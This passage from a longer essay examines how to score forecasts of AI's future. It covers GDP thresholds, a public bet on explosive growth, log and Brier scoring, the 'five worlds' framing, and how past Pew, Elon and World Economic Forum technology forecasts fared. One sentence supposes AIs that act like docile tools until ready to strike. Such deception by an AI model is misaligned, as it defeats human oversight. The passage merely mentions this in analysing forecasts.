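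| Utopian | GDP per capita is outside that range, median income and life expectancy are both higher than in 2026, and world population has not fallen by a tenth |
| Dystopian | World population has fallen by a tenth or more, or GDP per capita is outside that range and neither median income nor life expectancy is higher than in 2026 |
| Both | GDP per capita is outside that range, only one of median income and life expectancy is higher than in 2026, and world population has not fallen by a tenth |

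The "both" row is necessary because a large change can easily make people live longer while making most of them poorer. Without that row, someone would have to decide in 2037 whether longer lives outweigh lower incomes, and the forecasters would have a stake in the answer.

### Thresholds and small print

A threshold is easier to set for how rich people will be than for how fast the economy will grow. Moll and Imas (2026) recommend this in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* because small growth rates add up to a lot over time. An economy growing by only 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. Doubling in ten years takes 7.2% a year, which is above the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and below the 10–15% that they quote from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Doubling in a decade therefore separates the two views fairly well. For a dystopian forecast,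 the threshold could be a fall of a third, which would be worse than the Great Depression.

The partition measures GDP per capita against its earlier peak because an economy can grow very fast just by recovering from a slump. US GDP per capita more than doubled between 1933, the bottom of the Depression, and 1943, but in 1943 it was only about three quarters higher than at its 1929 peak.

A real bet uses the same safeguard. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US GDP per capita rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The terms, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), compare each quarter with the highest quarter recorded up to a year earlier and specify which data series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) to use. Only humans count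 as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the BEA's third estimate, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. If the BEA abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide.

The odds of 4 to 1 imply a probability of 20%. MacAskill's side presumably thinks explosive growth is more likely than that, and Moll's side thinks it less likely. MacAskill's side may need to believe the probability is well above 20%, because $40,000 would matter less during an economic explosion than it does now.

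The bet and the ten-year threshold can give different results. One year of 15% growth and nine years of 1.9% would raise GDP per capita by 36% over a decade. MacAskill would win the bet if the fast year came by 2033, but the economy would be far from doubling. Someone who forecasts "explosive growth" has to specify in advance which of the two they mean.

Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2030* uses finer bins. Traders buy contracts on growth in that year, with bins from "0.0% or below" to "6.1% or above". No result can fall between the bin that ends at 6.0% and the one that begins at 6.1%, because the BEA publishes the figure to one decimal place. The first published estimate decides the outcome. Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2036* is the same kind of contract for growth ten years away. The 2030 prices can't distinguish rapid growth from explosive growth, because 7% and 30% both fall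 in the top bin.

Ten years may be too short to score some two-sided forecasts. A forecaster who has 2060 in mind can be scored sooner on early indicators or conditional forecasts. Interest rates may also already reflect some of what investors expect.

### A bet against the middle

Once the outcomes are defined, the forecaster gives each a probability. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses only GDP per capita, with three possible outcomes for the decade to the end of 2036. Collapse means a fall of a third or more from the earlier peak, explosive growth means at least a doubling, and anything in between is ordinary.

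Suppose a two-sided forecaster gives 45% to collapse, 10% to an ordinary decade and 45% to explosive growth. A trend forecaster gives 5%, 90% and 5%, and an undecided forecaster gives a third to each outcome. The table shows their log scores and Brier scores. For both, closer to 0 is better.

| Forecaster | Log score if ordinary | Log score if explosive | Brier score if ordinary | Brier score if explosive |
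|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided (45/10/45) | −2.30 | −0.80 | 1.215 | 0.515 |
| Trend (5/90/5) | −0.11 | −3.00 | 0.015 | 1.715 |
| Undecided (equal thirds) | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Each forecaster gives collapse and explosive growth the same odds, so the scores for a collapse are the same as for an explosion.

Once it has probabilities attached, a forecast of "utopia or dystopia" is a bet against an ordinary decade, even though the phrase sounds as if it covers every outcome. A forecaster who took the phrase literally and gave 50% to each extreme would do very badly if the decade were ordinary, with a Brier score of 1.5 and a log score of minus infinity.

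The two-sided forecaster should expect a better score than the trend forecaster if the chance of an ordinary decade is below 50%, and a worse one if it is above 50%. The two-sided forecaster should expect to beat the undecided forecaster only if that chance is below about 20% (22% on the Brier score). So anyone who presents two extreme futures as the main possibilities ought to be very confident that nothing in between will happen, but people who do this seldom argue for that.

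The log score also shows how little the two-sided forecaster knows about direction. In an explosive decade, the score of −0.80 is the sum of −0.11 for having given 90% to something extreme and −0.69, the same as for a coin toss, for having given even odds on which extreme it would be. An optimist who had given 80% to explosive growth would have scored −0.22, but would have scored much worse than the two-sided forecaster if the economy had collapsed.

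Whether equal thirds is a neutral baseline depends on how the three bins are drawn. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reviews Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on how well experts forecast. One of Tetlock's questions asked whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. All three outcomes are quite plausible, so equal thirds was hard to beat, and the experts barely beat it. Collins repeats the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the experts might have done very well if the options had included absurd ones, such as growth of a million per cent. If the bins are collapse, ordinary growth and explosive growth, equal thirds gives a two-thirds chance to outcomes that the US economy has not had in 150 years.

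A better baseline uses the historical record. Measured from the first year of each decade to the last, US GDP per capita never doubled or fell by a third in the 15 decades from 1870 to 2020. A rule from the mathematician Laplace adds one to the count of each outcome, so an event that has never happened still gets some probability. That gives collapse a probability of 1/18 (about 6%), an ordinary decade 16/18 (about 89%) and explosive growth 1/18 (about 6%).

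This baseline is almost identical to the trend forecaster's forecast. If the decade is ordinary, the trend forecaster gets an excellent log score of −0.11, but shows hardly any skill because the baseline gets −0.12. If growth explodes, the two-sided forecaster beats the baseline by about 2.1. Some may object to a baseline drawn from the past because AI is different from anything that came before. That may well be true, and forecasters can show it by beating the baseline. So far, the aggregate statistics have not changed much. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small, and they attribute the recent pickup in productivity to factors that predate generative AI.

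A single decade is informative here because the two forecasts are so far apart, although one score is usually weak evidence about a forecaster. An ordinary decade is nine times as likely on the trend forecaster's odds as on the two-sided forecaster's. A reader who starts out thinking the two equally credible should therefore be 90% confident in the trend forecaster's odds after an ordinary decade, and 90% confident in the two-sided forecaster's after an explosive one.

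Wynne and Derr write that there is "little" evidence for putting "much weight" on the extremes. That wording would fit the trend forecaster's numbers, but it might also mean a probability of 1% or 10% for each extreme.

### Who decides which world we are in?

GDP bins are easy to settle and miss much of what people care about. Another approach is to describe whole worlds. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, sketched five in 2023:

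- **AI-Fizzle:** progress runs out of steam, and AI disappoints much as nuclear power did.
- **Futurama:** AI is as important as the industrial revolution, and mostly good.
- **AI-Dystopia:** AI is equally important, but brings surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite.
- **Singularia:** AI becomes something like a new species and treats people as benevolent gods would.
- **Paperclipalypse:** a new species of this kind causes human extinction.

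This list separates size from direction quite well. Futurama and AI-Dystopia match in size but differ in direction, as do Singularia and Paperclipalypse, and AI-Fizzle is neither utopia nor dystopia. But Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities and did not intend the worlds as a partition. They wrote that humanity might end up in a mixture of them or in none, or might move from one to another.

Other people have supplied probabilities for the five worlds. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on them, and Manifold, where people trade with play money, has a separate market called *Which AI future will we get?* At one point Manifold traders put AI-Fizzle at 6%, Futurama at 36%, AI-Dystopia at 9%, Singularia at 19% and Paperclipalypse at 30%, which gave nearly even odds on whether civilisation would recognisably continue. The five probabilities add up to 100%, so anyone could calculate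 a score once the outcome was known.

But somebody has to decide which world has come about. On Manifold that is the market's creator, who will choose the closest option if none applies and use the market's own prices as a guide. The creator admits that the market is as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. If prices help decide the outcome, traders can profit by guessing what other traders will think, whatever happens in the world.

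An independent judge would have trouble too. Aaronson and Barak point out that some people could call a future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia, just as people now disagree about whether technology has mainly lifted billions out of poverty or mainly entrenched inequality. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg would fit, Aaronson replied that it would probably belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on what one thinks of being a cyborg. The judge might also be deceived, because in one version of Paperclipalypse the AIs behave like the docile tools of Futurama until they are ready to strike.

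Extinction causes a further problem, since nobody would be left to calculate the score. Suppose the two-sided forecaster's 45% for collapse really means extinction. The forecaster will be scored only if humanity survives, so the best-scoring report gives extinction no probability and states the odds given survival, which are about 18% for an ordinary decade and 82% for explosive growth. This is why the partition above counts a fall of a tenth in world population, or about 800 million people, as dystopian. Plenty of survivors could still check the forecast.

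A question can avoid some of these disputes by asking how much a technology will matter instead of whether it will be good or bad. Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has surveyed several hundred experts every month. The institute asked them to rank AI's eventual significance against past technologies. According to the economics blog Money and Banking, they most often chose the tier of electricity and the automobile, and they gave about a one in three chance to the tier of the printing press. Two experts can agree that AI will matter as much as the car even if they disagree about whether cars have been good for the world.

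To score direction as well, a question could be about people's opinions, such as whether more than half of adults in a named survey in 2036 will say that AI has made their lives better. A clairvoyant could answer that without any judgement. But people in a surveillance state may not answer honestly, and a survey leaves out anyone AI has killed.

### Scenarios push probabilities up

Well-written scenarios of the future are persuasive, and Tetlock's 2005 book reports experiments in which thinking through detailed scenarios made experts' forecasts worse. The scenarios covered the break-up of Canada, which was then facing a referendum on Quebec's independence, and the Japanese economy. For Canada, Tetlock divided the question of a break-up into many branches that combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony, and the experts gave each branch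 a probability.

Their probabilities for the simple question had added up to about 1, as they should, but Collins reports that their probabilities for the branches added up to 1.58 on average. The average total was highest, at 2.09, among the forecasters Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many small ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. The foxes could imagine how each story might happen, so each seemed likely. Caplan (Econlib, 2006) adds that foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected, and that the exercise raised people's probabilities for events that didn't happen.

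Rescaling the probabilities until they add to 1 isn't enough. When the experts did this, they didn't return to their original estimates, and the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

The same thing could easily happen to someone who thinks about AI. Suppose a person starts with the trend forecaster's 5/90/5, then reads a gripping account of utopia and another of extinction. They learn nothing new about AI, but both futures are now easy to picture, so they raise each to 25%. Gripping accounts of 2% growth are rare, so they leave the ordinary decade at 90%. The total is now 140%, and rescaling it to 100% gives a forecast of 18/64/18. An ordinary decade would earn this forecast a log score of −0.44, compared with −0.11 for the original.

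Detail also makes a single story seem more likely than it is. Under the conjunction rule, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports that people break this rule when the combination makes a more typical or coherent story. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on their work, describes a Cold War experiment in which one group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a suspension would follow, and gave a higher number. The essay suggests counting the details in a futurist's predictions. If a story about AI needs four things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 41% chance.

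The simplest protection is to forecast from the top down. A forecaster first decides how likely an ordinary decade is, then divides the remaining probability between the extremes, and only then reads the stories. Writing some detailed stories about ordinary futures also helps. Scenarios can be useful when handled this way. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes the training for a later forecasting tournament, where some people learned to develop scenarios, consider best and worst cases, and make the probabilities of their options add to 100%. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) also recommends combining scenarios with probabilities.

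### What a precise question leaves out

The most serious objection to this approach is that a precise question may miss what the forecaster meant. Suppose someone had predicted in 1970 that computers would matter more to the future than rockets. They would have been right, but it is hard to write a precise question whose answer would show this. A question about the share of GDP spent on computers would miss software that people use for free, and the answer to a question about the number of computers would depend on whether a washing machine with a chip counts as one.

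Claims about AI's capabilities need their own questions, because there is evidence that GDP questions miss much of the disagreement about AI. Money and Banking reports a separate exercise in which experts forecast growth under different assumptions about AI's progress. Disagreement about what AI will be able to do explained only a tiny fraction of the differences between their forecasts of GDP growth in 2030. Moll and Imas, for example, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they expect growth to stay in single digits. If growth stays at around 4% a year until the end of 2033, Moll will win his bet, but that won't be evidence against MacAskill's view of the technology.

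The partition above has a similar flaw. A police state that used AI to watch everyone but kept them rich and healthy would count as utopian. Adding a measure of political freedom would fix this case but probably lead to other misclassifications.

Still, the objection is much stronger for the direction of change than for its size. A two-sided forecaster may reasonably complain that median income doesn't capture the good life, but would find it harder to object to a question about whether anything drastic will happen, since both halves of the forecast depend on it. If GDP per capita, life expectancy, population and employment in 2036 are all close to what the old trends implied, few people would accept that the world had become a utopia or a dystopia. Yudkowsky's scenario is an exception, because everything looks normal until the end.

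A forecaster can test a draft question by looking for outcomes in which they would be scored as wrong but still think they had been right. If there are several, they need to change the question or add others. A set of five or six questions will usually match the original claim more closely than any single one. But the forecaster must say in advance how much each question counts, because afterward they may be tempted to give the most weight to the ones that came out well.

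## How did paired forecasts from a decade or more ago turn out?

Forecasters paired good and bad futures long before the current AI boom, and some of their target dates have passed. Since 2004, the Pew Research Center and Elon University have regularly asked technology experts how the internet will affect society. Four of the early surveys were about 2020 and a later one was about 2025. For the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), 816 technology executives and experts estimated when 21 technologies would become mainstream.

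We can usually check how far a technology has spread, and the experts tended to expect changes too soon. They disagreed most about whether the effects would be good, which is much harder to check.

### How the surveys worked

Pew and Elon call their surveys "canvassings" because the respondents were not a random sample, so the percentages describe only the people who replied. Anderson (2014), who directs Elon's half of the project, called the exercise "non-scientific" in *What will digital life look like in 2025?*. For that round, Pew and Elon invited more than 12,000 people, including experts from earlier rounds and members of mailing lists for internet researchers. About 2,550 answered at least one question, and 84% of them were in North America.

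The question format changed over time. In 2005–06 and 2007–08, respondents agreed or disagreed with a single statement about 2020. In 2009–10 and 2011, they chose between two opposed scenarios. The round on 2025 mixed yes/no questions with open ones.

The organisers published the share of respondents who picked each answer, which is not a probability. If every respondent thought a statement was 55% likely, they would all agree with it and the published figure would be 100%. When 56% agree, the group's average probability could be as low as 28%, if those who agreed thought the statement just over 50% likely and everyone else thought it impossible. It could be as high as 78%, if those who agreed were certain and everyone else thought it almost 50% likely. We learn even less from a choice between two scenarios, because a respondent can think both unlikely and still pick one.

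### Eight forecasts about 2020

In 2020 the organisers went back to eight of their topics. The table gives the findings that Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020), in *Predicting the Internet*, reached on each. (Their summary and their detailed account give different dates for two of the questions. The table follows the detailed account.)

| Statement about 2020 | Respondents | Finding in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
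| The internet has enhanced human intelligence (2009–10) | 81% chose this, 16% the opposite | Mixed research, no verdict |
| Social tolerance has advanced significantly, largely thanks to the internet (2007–08) | 56% disagreed | Concern about hate groups and polarisation, no explicit verdict |
| Western technology firms face penalties for helping repressive governments (2011) | 51% chose this, 34% the opposite | Neither happened |
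| English has displaced some languages (2005–06) | 57% disagreed | The majority was "somewhat accurate" |
| Virtual reality makes people more productive and gets many addicted (2005–06) | 56% agreed | Not yet |
| Work and personal time have merged, to workers' benefit (2007–08) | 56% agreed | "Indisputably true", apart from some details |
| Anyone anywhere can get mobile service at very low cost (2005–06) | 56% agreed | Wide coverage, uneven prices |
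| Institutions are much more efficient and responsive (2009–10) | 72% chose this, 26% the opposite | Mixed, no verdict |

The question about intelligence came from a public argument between the writer Nicholas Carr, who asked in 2008 whether Google was making people stupid, and the futurist Jamais Cascio, who replied that technology was helping people find meaning in confusion. Most respondents sided with Cascio and chose the scenario in which the internet had made people smarter and better at making choices. In the other scenario, the internet had not done so and "could even" be lowering the IQs of heavy users.

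This pair is close to a partition, since the internet either enhanced intelligence or it didn't. But it fails the clairvoyance test, because the organisers didn't define intelligence, and a clairvoyant who knew every test result from 2020 would also need the results from a 2020 without the internet to score it. Vogels and colleagues cite a 2019 research review with some support for each side. Carr told them that a decade of research had strengthened his case. Cascio said he had entirely missed the internet's effect on emotion, and that Facebook had turned out to be more dangerous than Google. If he is right, neither scenario mentioned the most important effect.

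The statement about tolerance is easier to score because it named some measures: violence, sectarian strife, and acts of bigotry and hate crimes would all decline. Vogels and colleagues discuss the number of US hate groups and extreme content on YouTube, but they don't report the measures in the statement. The FBI counted about 7,600 hate crime incidents in the United States in 2007 and about 8,300 in 2020, though police forces report these voluntarily. The overall US rate of violent crime fell by more than a tenth over the same period. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts wars worldwide, recorded about 35 armed conflicts involving a state in 2007 and 56 in 2020. (Not all of these were sectarian.)

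One measure improved and two got worse, so the 56% who rejected the statement were right. But the statement was easy to reject correctly, because it would be false if any measure failed to improve or if the internet didn't deserve much of the credit. Tolerance also arguably did advance. According to Gallup, support for same-sex marriage among Americans rose from 46% in 2007 to 67% in 2020, and Christine Boese, a digital strategist and one of the pessimists the organisers interviewed again, pointed to growing acceptance of gay people.

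Neither of the 2011 scenarios described what happened. In one, a Western telecoms firm that helped an authoritarian government block protesters' internet access would suffer significant penalties in other markets. In the other, firms would earn significant income by censoring their services for such governments. By 2020, some social media companies had censored dissent at governments' request, others had given dissidents an outlet, and governments had shut down the internet 213 times in a single year.

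If we treat the shares as probabilities and leave out the 15% who chose neither scenario, the respondents gave 60% to the first scenario, 40% to the second and nothing to any other outcome. When neither scenario comes true, that forecast gets a Brier score of 1.52 and a log score of minus infinity. These scores are harsh on the respondents, because the organisers gave them only two options. They are fairer to a forecaster who chose to offer only utopia or dystopia.

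Of the eight, the statement about work and personal time looks like the clearest success, but only because Vogels and colleagues graded half of it. Respondents agreed that knowledge workers would have "willingly" given up the boundary between work and personal time and that the result would be a net positive. By the end of 2020 the pandemic had forced millions of people to work at home, but that doesn't show that they were willing or better off. According to GWI's *Prediction vs reality*, most people who predicted before 2020 that home working would be widespread in 2025 expected employers to introduce it to please younger workers. Scoring only the outcome would give those forecasters full marks even though they got the cause wrong.

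The statement about mobile phones was close, but wrong as written. Networks of 3G or better covered about 93% of the world's population in 2020, but only 54% of people were using the internet in 2019, and a gigabyte of mobile data cost an average of $75 in Zimbabwe. A forecast only that networks would cover "nine people in ten" would have been right.

### The organisers grade themselves

Only one of the eight statements in the table counts as clearly true, and only because nobody checked the part about benefits. Yet Lee Rainie, who ran Pew's half of the series, said in Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) that most of the experts' predictions for 2020 had been "striking in their accuracy". Vogels and colleagues are also more favourable in their headings than in their text. In the heading on virtual and augmented reality, they write that the experts' expectations are "starting to happen",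 but in the text they report that most people don't regularly use augmented reality, which 55% of respondents in 2007–08 had expected to be popular by 2020.

Rainie may have been thinking of the experts' written comments, some of which were very good, instead of their votes. David Clark, an internet pioneer at MIT, wrote in 2005–06 that English would be the common language online, that the use of local languages would surge, and that people would use more translation for simple purposes. Google Translate came out a few weeks after that survey closed.

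But the organisers collected comments from a very large number of people and interviewed nine of them again after the outcomes were known. Anybody who searches that many comments will find some that came true. To judge the group's foresight, a grader would need to draw comments at random, and preferably would not have taken part in the survey.

Vogels and colleagues are generous even to the comments they chose. They credit Louis Nauges, a technology strategist, with anticipating the implications of mobile connectivity well. In 2005–06 he correctly predicted that mobile internet would be dominant by 2020. But he also predicted that most mobile networks would by then provide at least one gigabit per second "anywhere, anytime", and that phones would hold no applications of their own. At the end of 2020 the average mobile download speed was around a twentieth of that, and people had many apps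 on their phones. Nauges called his predictions "reasonably accurate" in 2020. His speed forecast is among the easiest of the nine people's forecasts to check, because he gave a date and a number.

### Fifteen theses about 2025

No outside group seems to have published a systematic grading of the forecasts for 2025, but public statistics settle some of them.

Pew Research Center's *Digital Life in 2025* (2014) asked an open question about the internet's most significant effects by 2025, "good and/or bad", and sorted the answers from 1,867 people into 15 theses. Eight were hopeful, six were less hopeful, and the last advised that the best way to predict the future is to invent it. The organisers didn't publish how many people supported each thesis, so a scorer can't calculate each one's share of support.

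The respondents mostly agreed about the technology but disagreed about its consequences. They expected the internet to become like electricity, something people use without noticing. That has largely happened in rich countries, although the UN's International Telecommunication Union estimates that about a quarter of the world's population was still offline in 2025. They also expected wearable devices and augmented reality to give people quick feedback about their health. Smartwatches now do this, but augmented reality is still a niche product.

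Another thesis was that an education revolution would spread opportunities "with less money spent on real estate and teachers". The prediction about opportunities is too vague to check, but the one about spending was wrong for US public schools, which spent more per pupil after inflation in the early 2020s than in 2014 and employed more teachers.

Several of the theses could hardly have been wrong. One was that governments and companies would try to assert power over the internet and "at times succeed". Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 government shutdowns of the internet in 2024, but two would have been enough to make the thesis right. Another was that divides between rich and poor "may" expand and lead to "possible" violence. A third was that institutions "may not" respond quickly enough. The hopeful theses use "will" more consistently, so they could more easily have been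 wrong.

Individual respondents contradicted each other. Tim Bray, a software developer, expected conspiracy theories and ignorance "to recede to dark corners", while a retired management consultant expected more groupthink and a mob mentality. Because the organisers published both forecasts, at least one was bound to look right in 2025. The consultant seems to have come closer, but neither respondent named a measure for scoring their forecast.

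Only one of these forecasts included a probability, so it is the only one that anyone can score exactly. Robert McGrath, a retired software engineer, put the odds at 50/50 that cyberattacks would effectively destroy the internet by 2025. They didn't, so his forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.50. A forecast of 2% would have scored 0.0008.

John Markoff, a *New York Times* technology reporter, asked what would happen the first time someone answered the phone and heard what sounded like a parent or close friend but was really malware. Within a decade, criminals were using AI to clone relatives' voices. His scenario was specific, but he posed it as a question, without a date or a probability, so it can't be scored.

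In the same round, the organisers asked whether the Internet of Things (everyday objects that exchange data over the internet) would have "widespread and beneficial effects" on the public's everyday lives by 2025. According to CTOvision, a trade blog, 83% of the 1,606 respondents said yes. The question combines two forecasts, so people who expected connected devices to be widespread and harmful had to answer no, as did people who expected hardly any devices.

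### Jobs by 2025

The best-known question from this round was whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". In Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), 48% of the 1,896 people who answered said yes and 52% said no. Many of those who said yes feared mass unemployment and breakdowns in the social order.

Nothing like that had happened by the end of 2025. US employers had added more than 20 million jobs since January 2014, soon after most of the experts replied. Some of that reflects population growth, but the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job also rose, from 76.5% to 80.7%. If we treat the 48% as the probability that this share would fall, the group's Brier score would be 0.46, barely better than the 0.50 for equal odds.

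These figures can't be used to answer the organisers' question, because employment might have risen even more, or less, without AI and robots. To count the jobs that a technology has displaced and created, an economist has to estimate what would have happened without it. Marjory Blumenthal, a science policy analyst, warned in her answer that the wider effects might not be strictly attributable to automation, and that economic shocks like the oil price rises of the 1970s can have much larger effects. The pandemic six years later was such a shock.

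Total employment can also hide losses for particular groups. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. So the fears of mass unemployment by 2025 were wrong, but AI may still have displaced more jobs than it had created.

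Some respondents also understood the question differently. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, wrote that the answer would be yes if displacing jobs meant eliminating dull and unpleasant work, but he expected the number of jobs to stay the same. Markoff complained that the organisers hadn't offered the answer he thought correct, which was that it was too hard to predict. If respondents had been asked for probabilities, he could have said 50%.

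The 52% who said no gave different reasons. Some thought that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed. Others, like Clark, thought that machines would not be truly autonomous by 2025. Jari Arkko, an internet engineer, pointed out that some of the technologies would take a long time to deploy at scale. Both groups get the same score, although the first relied on a theory about labour markets and the second on a forecast about engineering. Which group was right matters a great deal for predicting whether AI will take jobs in the 2030s, because we can learn little about the effects of widespread robots from an economy in which they had barely arrived.

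The detailed forecasts in the comments are easier to grade. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's inventors, wrote that self-driving cars were very likely by 2025 and that Google search was likely to become a dialogue. He was right about both. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, expected that by 2025 teams of AI systems would read X-rays and call in humans only when the machines disagreed, which did not become normal practice. He also wrote that widespread use of autonomous cars and trucks would mean the immediate end of taxi and truck drivers. That forecast was conditional, and autonomous trucks were not widespread, so the growth in US heavy truck drivers from about 1.6 million in 2014 to about 2.1 million in 2024 doesn't yet count against him.

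### Twenty-one tipping points

The Forum's survey was the closest to scorable of these surveys. It set a threshold for each technology, such as driverless cars making up 10% of all cars on US roads. Respondents could say the threshold had already been reached, choose a range of years, or answer "never". They came from the information and communications industry, and Victoria Espinel, the head of a software trade association, chaired the council that ran the survey.

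For each threshold, the World Economic Forum reported the share of respondents who expected it to be reached within ten years and the average expected date. The average left out everyone who answered "never", so it makes the respondents' expectations look earlier and more certain than they were. The shares are therefore fairer to grade. In 20 of the 21 cases, more than half of the respondents expected the threshold to be reached by 2025. The table gives a sample.

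| Threshold | Share expecting it by 2025 | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 91% | Missed, since only about 74% of people were online |
| 90% of the population has regular internet access | 79% | Missed, at about 74% |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78% | Missed, at very roughly one in 100,000 |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76% | Missed |
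| 10% of world GDP is stored on blockchains | 58% | Missed, as all cryptocurrencies were worth under 3% of GDP |
| 90% of the population uses smartphones | 81% | True of US adults, false of the world |
| First government replaces its census with big data | 83% | Denmark did so in 1981, if official registers count |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86% | A San Francisco hospital had one in 2011, if a machine that prepares doses counts |
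| First city of over 50,000 people without traffic lights | 64% | Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already qualified |
| First AI on a corporate board | 45% | A Hong Kong firm announced one in 2014, without a legal seat |

Of the 21 forecasts on the full list, 11 clearly missed. Whether the other ten were hits depends on how one reads the threshold, and none clearly came true after the survey. Treating the shares as probabilities gives an average Brier score of 1.22 if all ten count as misses and 0.71 if all ten count as hits. Both are worse than the 0.50 for even odds. These scores are rough because the shares are not really probabilities.

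The respondents were mostly right about direction. In 2015, 43% of the world's population was online, and the World Economic Forum cited an expectation that three quarters would have regular access in "only a few years". It took about ten years. Bitcoin was worth roughly 0.025% of world GDP by the Forum's figures, so cryptocurrencies grew about a hundredfold relative to the economy and still fell well short of 10%. The forecast "blockchain will become much more important" would have counted as correct, which is a good reason to ask for thresholds. It also helps to ask for several, because someone who had given separate probabilities for 1%, 3% and 10% of GDP would get credit for foreseeing the growth and lose points only for overestimating it.

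The doubtful cases show that a threshold with a number and a date can still be badly defined. Thimphu has no traffic lights because its police direct traffic by hand, which is not what the Forum had in mind when it chose the absence of traffic lights as the mark of a "smart city". Questions about "first" events are especially prone to this problem, because one odd case anywhere in the world can settle them. A draft question of this type needs a search for existing examples before anyone forecasts it, and here that search would have found at least four.

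For most of the technologies, the Forum also listed positive effects, negative effects, and effects that were unknown or "cut both ways". Respondents gave dates for the thresholds, but no probabilities for the effects. The lists cover almost any outcome. The list for most people having a digital presence included more free speech and faster spread of information, but also identity theft, bullying, polarisation and inaccurate information. All of these have happened, but no plausible outcome by 2025 would have contradicted the list. For AI in corporate decision-making, the positive effects included "disease eradication" and the negative effects included "existential threat to humanity".

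Some effects on the lists are measurable. Driverless cars would improve safety and put taxi and truck drivers out of work, and official statistics cover both crashes and jobs. A forecaster could have predicted how many fewer deaths or jobs there would be once a tenth of cars were driverless. But that forecast would be conditional, like Boyd's, and no one could score it until that many cars were driverless.

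## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Pew and Elon University rated their own past surveys favorably. Other researchers have graded large collections of other people's old forecasts and put accuracy between about a third and about three quarters. The results vary partly because some forecasts were harder than others, but also because the graders followed different rules about vague wording, predictions that came true late, and near misses. Changing those rules can move a score by 20 percentage points or more.

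### The main studies

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half of them had arrived by the end of the century. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, but no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to computing already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, a trend that continued.

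*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how eight judges from industry and universities independently rated 100 forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant one that hadn't happened yet. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 met that standard.

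This rule is stricter than it looks. If six of eight judges think a forecast came true and rate it 2, and the other two rate it 3, the average is 2.25 and the forecast fails. The scale also combines whether something happened with how remarkable it was to foresee it, so only a surprising forecast can earn 1s to offset a doubtful judge's rating.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a trend line, were the most accurate and were better than experts' forecasts at predicting when something would happen. But experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true at some point. Shorter-range forecasts did better than longer-range ones, and forecasts about computers and robots did better than those about other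 technologies.

The same firm later did a larger study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, mostly by governments, the United Nations and research institutes. Researchers usually looked for two independent sources to check each forecast, and a senior analyst reviewed the result. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast about 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 35% of the forecasts succeeded. Success rates were 37% for technology, 41% for population and 18% for the economy.

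Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018), of the US Army's research laboratory, found a much higher average accuracy, 0.76, in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. They had experts use published information to assess forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. As in Albright's study, accuracy varied by subject. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than forecasts about weapons and other technologies with physical effects.

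Karnofsky points out in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that accuracy percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how hard the predictions were. Military planners in the 1990s could see many of the weapons of 2020 already in development, but Kahn and Wiener could not see human hibernation in development when they forecast it.

### What happened to the vague forecasts

Mullins's researchers extracted 769 forecasts and dropped only eight, because they contained vague terms such as "perhaps" or claims that one thing would cause another. If all eight had counted as failures, the success rate would still have been 34%. But the researchers checked only 435 of the remaining 761, because they ran out of time or couldn't find good enough information about what had happened. The table shows how much the success rate depends on how the forecasts are counted.

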